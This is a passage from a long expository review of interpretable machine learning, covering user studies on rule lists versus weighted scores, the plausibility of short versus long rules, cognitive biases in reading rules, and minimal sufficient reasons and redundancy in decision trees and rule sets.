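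The table came last here, whereas tables had beaten trees and rules in Huysmans and colleagues' study of business students. The participants at the checkpoint had a harder table to learn, because it contained eight percentages as well as eight decisions. They also had to work from memory. Tables are good for looking things up, but someone who has to act without one needs a model short enough to memorise.

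### Rules or weights?

The main readable alternative to a rule is a weighted score, and earlier studies conflicted on which is easier to use. Slack and colleagues found decision trees easier for people to simulate than logistic regression, while Hase and Bansal found a clear benefit from LIME's weights but none from a rule-based method. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) investigated why the results differ.

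The researchers trained small neural networks on two public datasets, one of wines and one of mushrooms, with six features in each. They then explained each network with a decision tree and with a list of weights. Both explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases used. Next, they ran an online experiment with 340 people, after a comprehension test had screened out another 300. Each person predicted the network's output for 40 cases, then tried to reverse its output for another 40 by changing a single feature, for a total of more than 27,000 trials. One group saw rules, another saw weights and a third saw a mixture. The researchers showed the explanation in some trials and hid it in others to measure what people remembered.

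| Correct predictions of the network's output | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Rules, wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People who had learned from weights predicted about equally well with and without them on the screen. For wines, this meant they did better than people who had learned from rules once the explanations were hidden (72.3% correct against 63.9%). For mushrooms, people who had learned from rules did much better while the explanations were visible (78.7% against 65.6%). The mushroom data contained more patterns that a simple sum cannot express, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

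Model size made no significant difference. Half of the design used trees two questions deep or models with three weights, and the other half used trees three questions deep or models with all six weights. This is only weak evidence against the value of brevity, because even the larger models were small.

Reversing the output was much harder. For wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from rules. These scores reflect more than how well people used the explanation, because people had to change the neural network's output, and the tree's thresholds only approximated where that output changed. Someone could cross the tree's threshold correctly and still fail. This cannot happen if a rule list makes the decision itself, as Rudin recommends.

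### A model of the reader

Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using these explanations. They first listened to 24 students think aloud. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the larger results. Others ignored the exact weights and went by whether important features looked high or low. With rules, students followed the tree from the top, comparing one value with one threshold at each step. When they had to reverse an output, many repeated a change that had worked before.

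CoXAM stores an explanation as separate items in memory. An item becomes easier to recall the more often and the more recently a person has used it. Leaving out random noise and a penalty for poorly matching items, its strength is

ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …),

where each t is the time since one use of the item. Take a threshold that someone used 4 seconds ago and also 100 seconds ago. Its strength is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. If the only use was 100 seconds ago, the strength is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. A person whose limit for recall was −1 would remember the threshold in the first case and not in the second.

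A plausible reason rules are hard to remember is that each question in a tree has several parts (the feature, the threshold and where each answer leads), while a weight is a single item. Someone who forgets one of those parts cannot continue along the path, whereas someone who forgets one weight can still add up the others. Thresholds are also easy to confuse when the same feature appears twice. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

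CoXAM then chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of a correct answer − cost of a second × expected number of seconds.

For wines, it estimated 9.1 seconds for following the tree and 11.1 for judging by high and low features. If the chances of a correct answer were 73% and 75%, and each second subtracted 0.02 from a method's value, following the tree would have a value of 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55, and judging by features 0.75 − 0.22 = 0.53. A hurried person would follow the tree, even though it was slightly less accurate.

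Across twelve combinations of dataset, format and visibility, CoXAM's accuracy at predicting the network differed from people's by about 2 percentage points on average. Rawshan and colleagues had first adjusted CoXAM to each participant's own answers, so predicting the results of an experiment that nobody has run yet would be a tougher test. They recommend using CoXAM to find likely misunderstandings early and then testing the explanation with real people.

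The number of rules may matter less for memory than what a person has to remember about each one. This could help explain why nearly everyone in the checkpoint experiment could reproduce the short tree, despite the finding that rules are hard to remember. That tree had three yes-or-no questions and no numbers, and participants had practised it to perfection. The wine tree had thresholds such as 0.56 and 0.72 for chemical properties that few people know.

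### Scorecards for photographs

A short model with simple arithmetic can also be hard to use if people cannot tell when its conditions apply. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes scorecards that imitate an image classifier's decisions about one kind of object. The program finds parts that recur across photographs, such as a bus's windows or wheels, and each part earns points if it covers enough of the picture. The school bus card has six parts, worth 4 or 2 points each, and a photograph needs 5 points to count as a school bus. Wheels and dark glass are worth 2 points each, so a vehicle that scores only for those parts gets 4 points and is rejected.

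In November 2026 the researchers reported a test with 30 volunteers and three such cards. For each card, volunteers studied six solved examples and then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photographs, without knowing what object it detected. Their predictions matched the classifier's answers on 60.4% of the photographs, where guessing would give 50% and perfect use of the cards 87.5%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the ease of working out how the classifier reached its answers at only 2.5 on average.

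Volunteers did best on photographs of the object itself, getting 79.3% right. On look-alikes that both the card and the classifier rejected, they were right 53.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The card accepted three photographs that the classifier rejected. Volunteers accepted these 70% of the time, which Tredowicz and colleagues take as a sign that the volunteers were following the card. But volunteers accepted 65% of all the photographs, so a general tendency to say yes could explain most of this result.

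No comparison group saw the solved examples without a card, so the cards may have contributed very little. A volunteer could have concluded from the examples that the classifier detected beagles, and ignored the points. The cards required easier arithmetic than the sleep apnoea score but harder judgements. A nurse using that score can look up whether a patient has hypertension, while a volunteer had to recognise an unnamed, coloured part and judge whether it covered enough of the photograph. On the beagle card, the required share was below 1% for some parts.

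### What should a rule learner penalise?

When readers can see the model, a penalty on the number of rules is a crude guide to effort, because it treats a rule that most people can skip the same as one that everyone must work through. The evidence from trees and aliens supports penalising the number of steps that a typical case needs, and adding a penalty for each unfamiliar concept. Repeated conditions seem to need little or no penalty. If people must remember the model, numerical thresholds probably need their own penalty, although no experiment here varied them separately.

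Three extra chunks would add about 18 seconds to a decision, or half an hour to a day of 100 loan applications. Whether that matters depends on the job. The delay is irrelevant to someone preparing an appeal against a refusal, but someone making a decision at a checkpoint could have only 18 seconds in total.

Lage and colleagues found the same trends for foods and medicines, and suggest that there may be general principles for designing explanations. But their two versions used the same logic and layout with different words, so agreement between them does not show much about problems with a different structure. Rawshan and colleagues used two real datasets and found that the format that worked better for wines did not work better for mushrooms.

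Editing a model's rules may also help people understand it. In a study with 43 participants, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that people who could rewrite the rules understood the model better than people who could only read them. In preparatory sessions with 14 other people, one of the most common requests was for help with choosing thresholds.

Participants knew nothing about the invented aliens, so prior knowledge could neither mislead nor help them. That is the reason for using aliens, but it is also a further limitation. A loan officer might apply a rule about missed payments faster than any rule about nodding aliens, but might also refuse an applicant with one missed payment because that seems prudent, even though the list allows it. Participants also had no way of noticing that a rule such as "calm aliens like spices" was wrong, which is what the doctors needed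 to do with the asthma rule.

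## Are shorter rules more convincing?

Most people have opinions about who repays loans, unlike what calm aliens like to eat, so someone reading a rule about a real subject will judge whether to believe it as well as work out how to apply it. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a model's plausibility as how likely a user is to accept it. They doubted that shorter rules are more plausible and ran five experiments to test this.

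### Why programs prefer short rules

A rule learner needs some preference for short rules, regardless of who will read them. Researchers often justify this preference by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simpler of two equally good explanations. In machine learning, the preference mainly helps to avoid overfitting, which means learning chance patterns that don't recur in new data.

Suppose the bank has records of 160 applicants, half of them refused, and 20 evenly split yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the outcome. The 40 possible rules with one condition each match about 80 applicants, and there is practically no chance that the bank refused all 80. The 496,128 possible rules with five conditions each match about five applicants. The chance that the bank refused all five is about one in 32, so thousands of these rules will match only refused applicants by luck.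 Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, adds that the training data would have contradicted a false short rule more easily, so a short rule that fits the data is more reliable.

These are reasons to expect better predictions, and none concerns the reader. The shortest description of something can be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow Randall Munroe's example of a driver told to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. That might be the most compact description of a route, but few drivers could follow it. Many researchers still treat brevity as a measure of interpretability. For instance, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, count parsimony among the qualities that ensure interpretability.

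### Identifying an elephant and describing one

In 1983 the machine learning researcher Ryszard Michalski distinguished two kinds of rule. A discriminative rule, such as "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant", separates one category from the others. A characteristic rule, such as "if it is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk", lists what the members of a category have in common. The discriminative rule is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn little from it. A company that wants to know what its customers are like also needs characteristic rules.

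A program can make a discriminative rule look more like a characteristic one by adding conditions to its "if" part. If every animal with a trunk is also large and grey, then "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" matches the same animals as "if it is large and grey and has a trunk, it is an elephant." Both rules fit the data equally well, so a program with a length penalty will always choose the shorter one.

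Fürnkranz and colleagues show two rule lists that each identify 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The program that produced the first list selected conditions that quickly exclude edible mushrooms. This list has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, and its first rule, "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The program that produced the second list gave more weight to keeping as many poisonous mushrooms as possible at each step. This list has 7 rules with 35 conditions in total. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and identifies 2,192 poisonous mushrooms.

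Which list is shorter depends on whether one counts rules or conditions. CORELS penalises the number of rules, so it would favour the second list, while a penalty on conditions would favour the first. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the long rules look more convincing, but a foul smell seems a good enough reason not to eat a mushroom.

### Earlier evidence from doctors and students

In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, summarised by Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Those explanations gave every feature a weight and separated the features that supported a diagnosis from those that counted against it. The experts may therefore have liked seeing evidence on both sides, as in Miller's later proposal,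 rather than the extra length. Gamberger and Lavrač came closer to testing length by keeping a short rule and listing "supporting factors" beside it, which are other features that differ greatly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions.

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models, including trees and rules from several algorithms. The students were probably familiar with the subject of one dataset, Labor, but not with that of the other, contact lenses. They found the larger models easier to understand for Labor and the smaller ones easier for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and features can help people who know the subject to follow a decision, but burden everyone else. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides familiarity.

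The content of a rule's conditions can matter as well as their number. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity constraints, which state the direction in which a feature should affect the outcome. The rule "if the applicant has three missed payments and a high income, refuse" breaks such a constraint because it treats a high income as a reason for refusal. The income condition might fit the training data slightly better, but a loan officer would probably distrust it. Pazzani and colleagues changed their rule learner to ignore feature values that usually go with a different outcome from the one the rule predicts.

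### Which of these two rules is more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by showing people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. They used four datasets: traffic accidents by country, quality of living by city, film ratings, and mushrooms. They expected people to understand these subjects but not to know whether a particular rule was true. In one mushroom pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores.

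Across the five experiments, 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgments. The rule comparisons paid seven cents per judgment. The instructions defined "plausible" as seeming reasonable or likely to be true, and warned that the rules might be wrong. Workers rated their preference within each pair from −2 (strongly for rule 2) to +2 (strongly for rule 1).

The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares judgments two at a time:

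τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) ÷ all comparisons.

Suppose rule 1 has three fewer conditions than rule 2 in one judgment, one more in another and four more in a third, and the preferences are −1, +2 and +1. The first judgment agrees with each of the others, because rule 1 is relatively longer there and also more popular. The last two disagree with each other, since the preference falls as the length difference rises. So τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A τ of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no tendency either way. (The actual calculation also has to allow for ties.)

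| Dataset | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ between length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People significantly preferred longer rules in the cities and mushrooms datasets, and showed no significant preference in the other two.

The mushroom result is the strongest in the table, but it depends on only ten pairs of rules. If a few of the long rules happened to mention something that sounded dangerous or safe, people's reactions to those words could look like a preference for length. Fürnkranz and colleagues also treated every judgment as independent, although each person could give several, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment is better evidence against a general preference for short rules than for a general preference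 for long ones.

### Reading "and" as "or"

People could favour long rules because they misread them. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone who is either a friend or a colleague. Suppose 300 of the bank's applicants have a high income, 200 have large savings and 100 have both. A rule for people with "high income and large savings" covers only the 100 who have both. A reader who interprets "and" as in the party invitation would count 400, and would expect each further condition to make the rule cover more people.

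To control for this, the researchers showed the same pairs to other workers, who first had to pass extra test questions. In these questions, one rule contained two conditions that could not both be true, so the right answer was to prefer the other rule. Among those who passed, τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference for longer rules, but not all of it.

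The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. The share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained were probably more careful readers in other ways too. The researchers also focused on the two datasets with the highest correlations in the first experiment. High results are often partly luck, so they would tend to fall in a repeat experiment even without a new test.

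### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known experiment on how people judge added detail is about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1983 whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In their study, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more likely than the first:

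P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction fallacy to the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller. Other researchers think people average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, or misunderstand "and". In one study, about a quarter of participants shaded a diagram as if "and" meant "or". Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) write in *The conjunction fallacy in perception* that the causes remain unclear and that most studies use stories that leave room for interpretation.

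The fallacy applies less directly to rules than to the statement about Linda. Adding "feminist" to that statement can only make it less likely to be true, but adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule narrows the cases it covers and can make its prediction for those cases more accurate. "If the applicant has missed payments and no savings, expect a default" may well be right more often than the same rule without the savings. So someone who prefers a longer rule has not necessarily made a logical mistake. In these experiments, though, most pairs of rules were about equally accurate, and people could not see the accuracy figures, so they had no reason based on the data to prefer the longer rule.

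### How many cases are behind a rule?

Rule-learning programs usually report two numbers with each rule, confidence and support. Confidence is the share of cases matching the rule for which the prediction is right. Support is the number of those cases that have the predicted outcome, often expressed as a share of the whole dataset.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave people this information for the film rules. One pair was about which films get bad ratings:

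- If a film is in English, its rating is bad. Of 995 matching films, 518 had bad ratings (52%).
- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, its rating is bad. Of 55 matching films, 29 had bad ratings (53%).

The second rule has slightly higher confidence but is based on far fewer cases. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55% for the first rule and about 40% to 66% for the second, so the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

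When people could see the figures, they preferred rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24), while support had no significant effect (−0.08). In the first experiment, where people could not see the confidence, it made no difference (0.00), so displaying the percentage seems to have changed their judgments. This was one dataset with 32 pairs and 160 judgments, but the result agrees with older findings in psychology that people neglect sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one, where a few births can shift the percentage a lot.

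Neglect of sample size is a serious problem if readers are expected to catch a program's mistakes. Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, because they fit small groups of cases more closely. The program's length penalty is meant to exclude such rules, but people who see only the results may choose them anyway. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, warn that people may overfit as learning algorithms do, so adding a person to the process may not prevent overfitting.

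### Relevant and familiar conditions

In the fourth experiment, other workers rated how strongly each condition, such as an Academy Award nomination, would influence the outcome. The rating of a rule's most relevant condition predicted the preferences from the first experiment for cities (τ = 0.31), films (0.22) and, more weakly, mushrooms (0.11), but not for traffic accidents. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make people prefer a rule.

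This also offers another explanation for the preference for long rules. Adding conditions to a rule can raise its highest relevance rating but never lower it, so a long rule has more chances to include something the reader finds relevant. Added conditions can lower the average rating, however, as when four low-rated conditions about stalks and gills are added to "odour is anise". For mushrooms, people tended to prefer the rule with the lower average (τ = −0.19).

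The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules with familiar conditions. According to the recognition heuristic, people who recognise only one of two things assume that it ranks higher. For example, many Westerners think Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how familiar each condition was from the PageRank of its Wikipedia article, a score that rises when many important pages link to a page. They found no significant relationship between this score and preference. That could mean familiarity doesn't matter, or that links between articles are a poor measure of what an online worker has heard of.

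Earlier work on the same kind of city data suggests that a rule's subject matter can easily outweigh its length. People gave high ratings to three single-condition rules: cities with many events have a high quality of living, so do hosts of the Summer Olympics, and African capitals have a low one. They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. People also tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged together. They found it believable that a city would have a high quality of living if it was a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but not if it was a capital of culture and the birthplace of many airlines.

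### Other biases, and what might help

Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases and related habits of thought that could distort how people read rules, and propose a remedy for each. Some of them are:

| Tendency | Possible effect on a reader of rules | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Believing repeated statements more | Overlapping rules make whatever they share seem truer | Remove or group similar rules |
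| Looking for evidence that confirms a belief | The reader picks out the rules that agree with them | Ask for evidence on both sides, and slow the reader down |
| Confusing a probability with its inverse | "Most people with low incomes default" becomes "most defaulters have low incomes" | Word the rule unambiguously |
| Giving most weight to what comes first | The top rules count for too much | Put the strongest rules first |
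| Treating all units as equal | A weak condition seems as important as a strong one | Show how much each condition contributes |

Some remedies have worked in other settings. In one study, instructions to consider both sides of an argument reduced a bias closely related to confirmation bias from 50% to 27.5%. Other remedies would be awkward to apply. For example, moving the strongest rule to the top of a rule list can change the list's decisions, because the order is part of the model, so anyone who moves it has to check that the decisions stay the same.

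Kliegr and colleagues found no earlier study of these biases in machine learning, and say that their remedies need testing. One remedy is to give plain counts, such as "80 out of 100", because people often reason better with counts than with percentages. But Fürnkranz and colleagues' film experiment had already used both, and people still ignored support. The experiment did not test percentages alone, so the counts may have helped a little. Kliegr and colleagues also suggest giving a range, such as "40% to 66%", which might be harder to overlook.

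The biases also lead to conflicting predictions. People tend to want more information even when it is useless, so they should like a rule with an extra weak condition. But weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, so they should dislike the same rule. A programmer could use a list that includes both tendencies to explain either result after the fact, but not to decide whether to add the condition. Kliegr (2017), the doctoral thesis behind the experiments, claims evidence for neglect of sample size but only limited evidence for several other biases, including the misunderstanding of "and".

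### Should a program try to be convincing?

There is a reasonable case for making rules more plausible. Kononenko's doctors would not use rules they had rejected, however accurate those rules were. Many datasets support many equally good models, so a program can often choose the one that readers prefer without losing accuracy. One group modified a rule learner to favour conditions with related meanings, and found that accuracy did not fall significantly. *PREF-XAI* (2026) adapts rules to individual readers. The user ranks some sample rules, and the program infers what they value and selects further rules to match. Ranking 7 to 12 rules seemed a good compromise between accuracy and effort. But the tests used a simulated user, so they show that the program can recover someone's preferences without showing whether rules chosen this way help people make decisions.

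Readers can form different beliefs from two rules that fit the data equally well. Fürnkranz and colleagues show several rules about unemployment in French departments, the country's administrative districts. One predicts low unemployment for departments with a large area and a large population, two conditions that clearly belong together. Others combine conditions that go together less naturally, such as latitude and population. All of the rules make a similar split between mainland France and its overseas departments, where unemployment is high. A reader who accepts the rule about area and population might start to think about the advantages of large labour markets and miss this geographic pattern. The same reader might have checked where the departments are if the rule had seemed less natural.

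The pneumonia project is an even better argument against hiding implausible rules. The researchers found the asthma problem because the rule was hard to believe. Suppose the program had instead used a feature that usually goes with asthma, such as an earlier visit to a lung specialist. Doctors might have approved the rule "Patients who have seen a specialist have a lower risk" because it sounds convincing, and the hospital would then have sent many of the same asthmatic patients home. A rule can also seem plausible because it matches a prejudice. People may have liked the rule about African capitals because it fitted the facts they knew or because it fitted a stereotype, and their ratings would not show a program that learned from them which reason applied.

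*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) points the same way, although it compares pairs of written answers to clinical cases rather than rules. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

Pazzani's constraints are a safer way to use people's beliefs than plausibility ratings are, because somebody has to state each belief before the program applies it, and other experts can then dispute it. A constraint that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have made the pneumonia model safer to use, and a mistaken constraint would at least be on record. Plausibility ratings mix such knowledge with the effects of misread words, neglected sample sizes and other influences on the reader.

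Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who finds a rule plausible has often misunderstood it. They propose that a rule should seem as plausible as the data warrant, not as plausible as possible. By that standard, a good presentation makes people more willing to accept rules that hold up on new cases and less willing to accept rules that don't. Researchers could measure this by showing readers both kinds of rule, but counting how often readers prefer long or short rules is not enough.

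## Can a rule model be easy to read and still mislead?

Even a careful reader without these biases can draw a false conclusion from a rule list, because the line that decides a case is often only part of the reason for the decision. For instance, applicants with an income of at least 30,000 get a loan under line 2 of the bank's list, but only if they were not already refused under line 1.

Reading the whole path to a decision fixes this problem, but the path can include conditions that didn't affect the decision. The path of the applicant with savings of 15,000 requires fewer than two missed payments, income below 30,000, and savings of at least 10,000, but he would have got the loan at any income.

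A line can leave out something serious. Suppose the bank adds a line just above the last one: "Otherwise, if the applicant is a man with an income of at least 15,000, grant." A woman with no missed payments, an income of 20,000 and savings of 4,000 is then refused under the last line, "otherwise, refuse". That line does not mention sex, although the bank would have lent to a man with the same finances.

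### Minimal sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining features are. It is minimal if dropping any one of its conditions destroys the guarantee. In symbols, a set of features X is sufficient for the output c of a case v if, for every possible case x,

(x agrees with v on every feature in X) → the model's output for x is c.

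For conditions such as "savings of at least 10,000", x only has to meet the same conditions, not match the exact amounts. To find a minimal reason for the applicant's loan, start with his path and try to drop each condition in turn:

- Without the condition on missed payments, the rest would also fit someone with three missed payments, whom the bank refuses. The condition has to stay.
- Without the condition on income, the bank still always lends, under line 2 if the income is high and under line 3 if it is low. The condition can go.
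- Without the condition on savings, the rest would also fit someone with a low income and savings of 4,000, whom the bank refuses. The condition has to stay.

The minimal reason is therefore fewer than two missed payments and savings of at least 10,000.

A decision can have several minimal reasons of different lengths. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a three-line list in which two features together guarantee the output for one case, and a third feature guarantees it alone. At the bank, an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 40,000 and savings of 15,000 gets her loan under line 2. Her payment record and income are one minimal reason, and her payment record and savings are another. If the bank mentions only her income, she may wrongly conclude that it would have refused the loan if she had earned less.

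We can also use a full set of minimal reasons to answer the contrastive questions Miller emphasised, because a change reverses the decision only if it makes every reason false. Two missed payments would make both of hers false. Otherwise, her income and savings would both have to fall below their thresholds.

### How does a program find these reasons?

In a decision tree, the program compares the applicant's path with every path that leads to a different outcome, and the conditions it keeps must rule out all of those paths. The bank's tree has two paths to a refusal. One requires two or more missed payments, so only the applicant's payment record rules it out. The other requires fewer than two missed payments, a low income and low savings. He meets the first two requirements, so only his savings rule it out. The program therefore keeps the conditions on missed payments and savings and drops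 the one on income.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that the work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features, so a computer can do it in almost no time. Finding the shortest of all the reasons is NP-hard even for trees, which means no known method solves every instance quickly.

For rule lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one minimal reason is NP-hard. Unlike a tree, a rule list doesn't set out every route to each outcome. A case reaches line 20 only if it fails all 19 lines above, and it can fail a line by missing any one of its conditions. With three conditions per line, that allows more than a billion combinations. The proof builds on the fact that a rule list can encode a logic puzzle. Each line matches the cases that break one of the puzzle's constraints,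 so a case reaches the last line only if it solves the puzzle.

Such results describe the worst case as lists grow, so we can infer little from them about a list of four lines. In *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023), programs checked each explanation in a fraction of a second. The paper also gives a method that a person could follow. The person starts with the conditions of the line that decided the case. Then, for each earlier line with a different outcome, they add the first condition that the case fails. For the applicant with savings of 15,000, this gives his savings and his payment record, which together are the minimal reason.

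The recipe always gives a sufficient reason, but not always a minimal one. One example in the paper is a list of six rules and a default, with six yes-or-no features. The rule that decides the case has three conditions, but the minimal reason leaves out one of them and adds a condition on a feature that appears only in other rules. The paper's discussion of this list contains an error. It gives the output as 0 when every feature is 0, then offers two reasons that each guarantee an output of 1.

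### Redundant paths in decision trees

A path through a decision tree is redundant if it contains a condition that could be dropped without changing the prediction. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found one in a tiny tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. Its path for humid, overcast days includes both conditions, but the tree predicts "play" on every overcast day. In some of the trees they tested, redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs.

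Two of the four paths in the bank's tree have the same problem. One is the path of the applicant whose low income did not matter. The other leads to a refusal for low income and low savings but also includes "fewer than two missed payments", although more missed payments would not have helped.

Reordering the questions cannot remove the problem. The bank has exactly two minimal reasons for lending: a good payment record with enough income, and a good payment record with enough savings. A tree without redundancy would need one path for each. But some applicants satisfy both reasons, and each applicant follows only one path through a tree. So at least one path to a loan must include an extra condition to separate it from the others.

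The number of irrelevant conditions on a path can be almost as large as the number of features. Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one at a time, so an applicant who has only the last one gets a path of ten conditions, nine of them irrelevant to the refusal. The tree still needs all ten checks, because removing any of them would change the decision for some other applicant.

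In a 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues found redundant paths in trees from textbooks and surveys, and in trees from algorithms designed to find the smallest accurate tree. In published examples of such optimal trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, from the research behind GOSDT, classifies tic-tac-toe boards and has a path with five conditions, two of which are enough to determine the classification. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

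They conclude that such models are not interpretable in practice, but they measure interpretability by how short and correct the reasons are, and did not test any readers. A redundant condition does no harm to a nurse who only wants the tree's output. It is more likely to mislead someone who asks why the tree gave that output, since people tend to assume that an explanation includes only what matters. An auditor who sees "woman" on the path to a refusal might suspect discrimination even if the tree would have refused a man too.

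### Rules that contradict each other

Rule sets don't use "otherwise", but their rules can contradict each other. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) say in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that two rules overlap if some possible case satisfies both. The bank's two rules for granting a loan overlap harmlessly because both have the same outcome. Overlapping rules with different outcomes conflict, which the paper calls negative overlap.

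Suppose an engineer turns the bank's list into a rule set just by deleting "otherwise". Under one rule, the bank now refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, and under another it lends to anyone with an income of at least 30,000. A well-paid applicant with three missed payments satisfies both. The program needs a way to choose between the rules, and the applicant can't predict the bank's decision from either rule alone.

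Siala and colleagues call a condition redundant if removing it doesn't change which cases the rules cover for each outcome. A condition can be redundant because the rule's other conditions already imply it. For example, "older than 10" adds nothing to a rule for people with a salary if only adults have salaries. A condition can also be redundant because other rules with the same outcome already cover the cases it excludes. The applicant's "income below 30,000" is redundant for this reason.

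With these definitions, they prove when a person can use a rule as its own explanation, provided the rule's conditions name exact values. If a rule applies to a case and conflicts with no other rule, its conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction. If no rules in the model conflict and the rule has no redundant conditions, that reason is also minimal.

They then checked how often models from standard tools met these requirements. The table leaves out models for which the analysis took more than an hour.

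| Tool and type of model | Models analysed | Average number of rules | Conflicting pairs | Models with conditions made redundant by other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, rule sets | 115 | 175 | 50% | 13 |
| Boomer, combined rules | 164 | 97 | 99% | 20 |
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 175 | 35 | none | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, optimal classification trees | 177 | 17 | none | 135 |

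Each percentage is a share of the rule pairs that have different outcomes. Trees cannot have conflicts, since each case follows a single path, but every scikit-learn tree in the table had redundant conditions. On average, other rules made 33% of the conditions in those trees redundant, compared with 10% in the optimal trees that had redundant conditions.

The figures may overstate how often conflicts arise in practice. A pair counts as conflicting if even one conceivable case satisfies both rules, and the researchers excluded only logical impossibilities, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Half of Orange's pairs could therefore conflict even if fewer than half of its users ever met a conflict. Siala and colleagues acknowledge that Boomer's result is unsurprising, because Boomer gets its accuracy by combining many overlapping rules.

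Some models make predictions by adding up the effects of rules. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three such methods, RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS. Rules about the same features can apply together and push the prediction in opposite directions, so a reader cannot take any one of them as the model's conclusion. The paper stresses that this is not a mathematical error, but it makes a prediction laborious to trace. The same could happen with CLIPPER, the program that has a language model write weighted rules.

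A rule set can also have gaps, where no rule applies and a default decides. Antony and colleagues complain that recent algorithms often produce rule sets that predict well but cover few cases, leaving many decisions without a rule to explain them. The bank's rule set, for example, has two rules for lending and refuses everyone else by default, so refused applicants have no rule that explains the decision.

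Rules produced after the fact can also conflict. Siala and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that explains each prediction with a rule meant to be sufficient for it. Across three datasets and four types of model, between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different outcomes conflicted. The highest rate came from a loan dataset, where two customers could receive contradictory explanations.

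### Can simplification fix this?

Most of these faults have a remedy. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, a group that includes Rudin, concede that decision trees "can be misleading" because a tree imposes an order of questions that its decisions may not require. Their program rewrites a tree as a short list of alternatives for each outcome, with no redundant conditions. For the bank, it would produce:

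- Grant if the applicant has fewer than two missed payments and an income of at least 30,000, or fewer than two missed payments and savings of at least 10,000.
- Refuse if the applicant has two or more missed payments, or an income below 30,000 and savings below 10,000.

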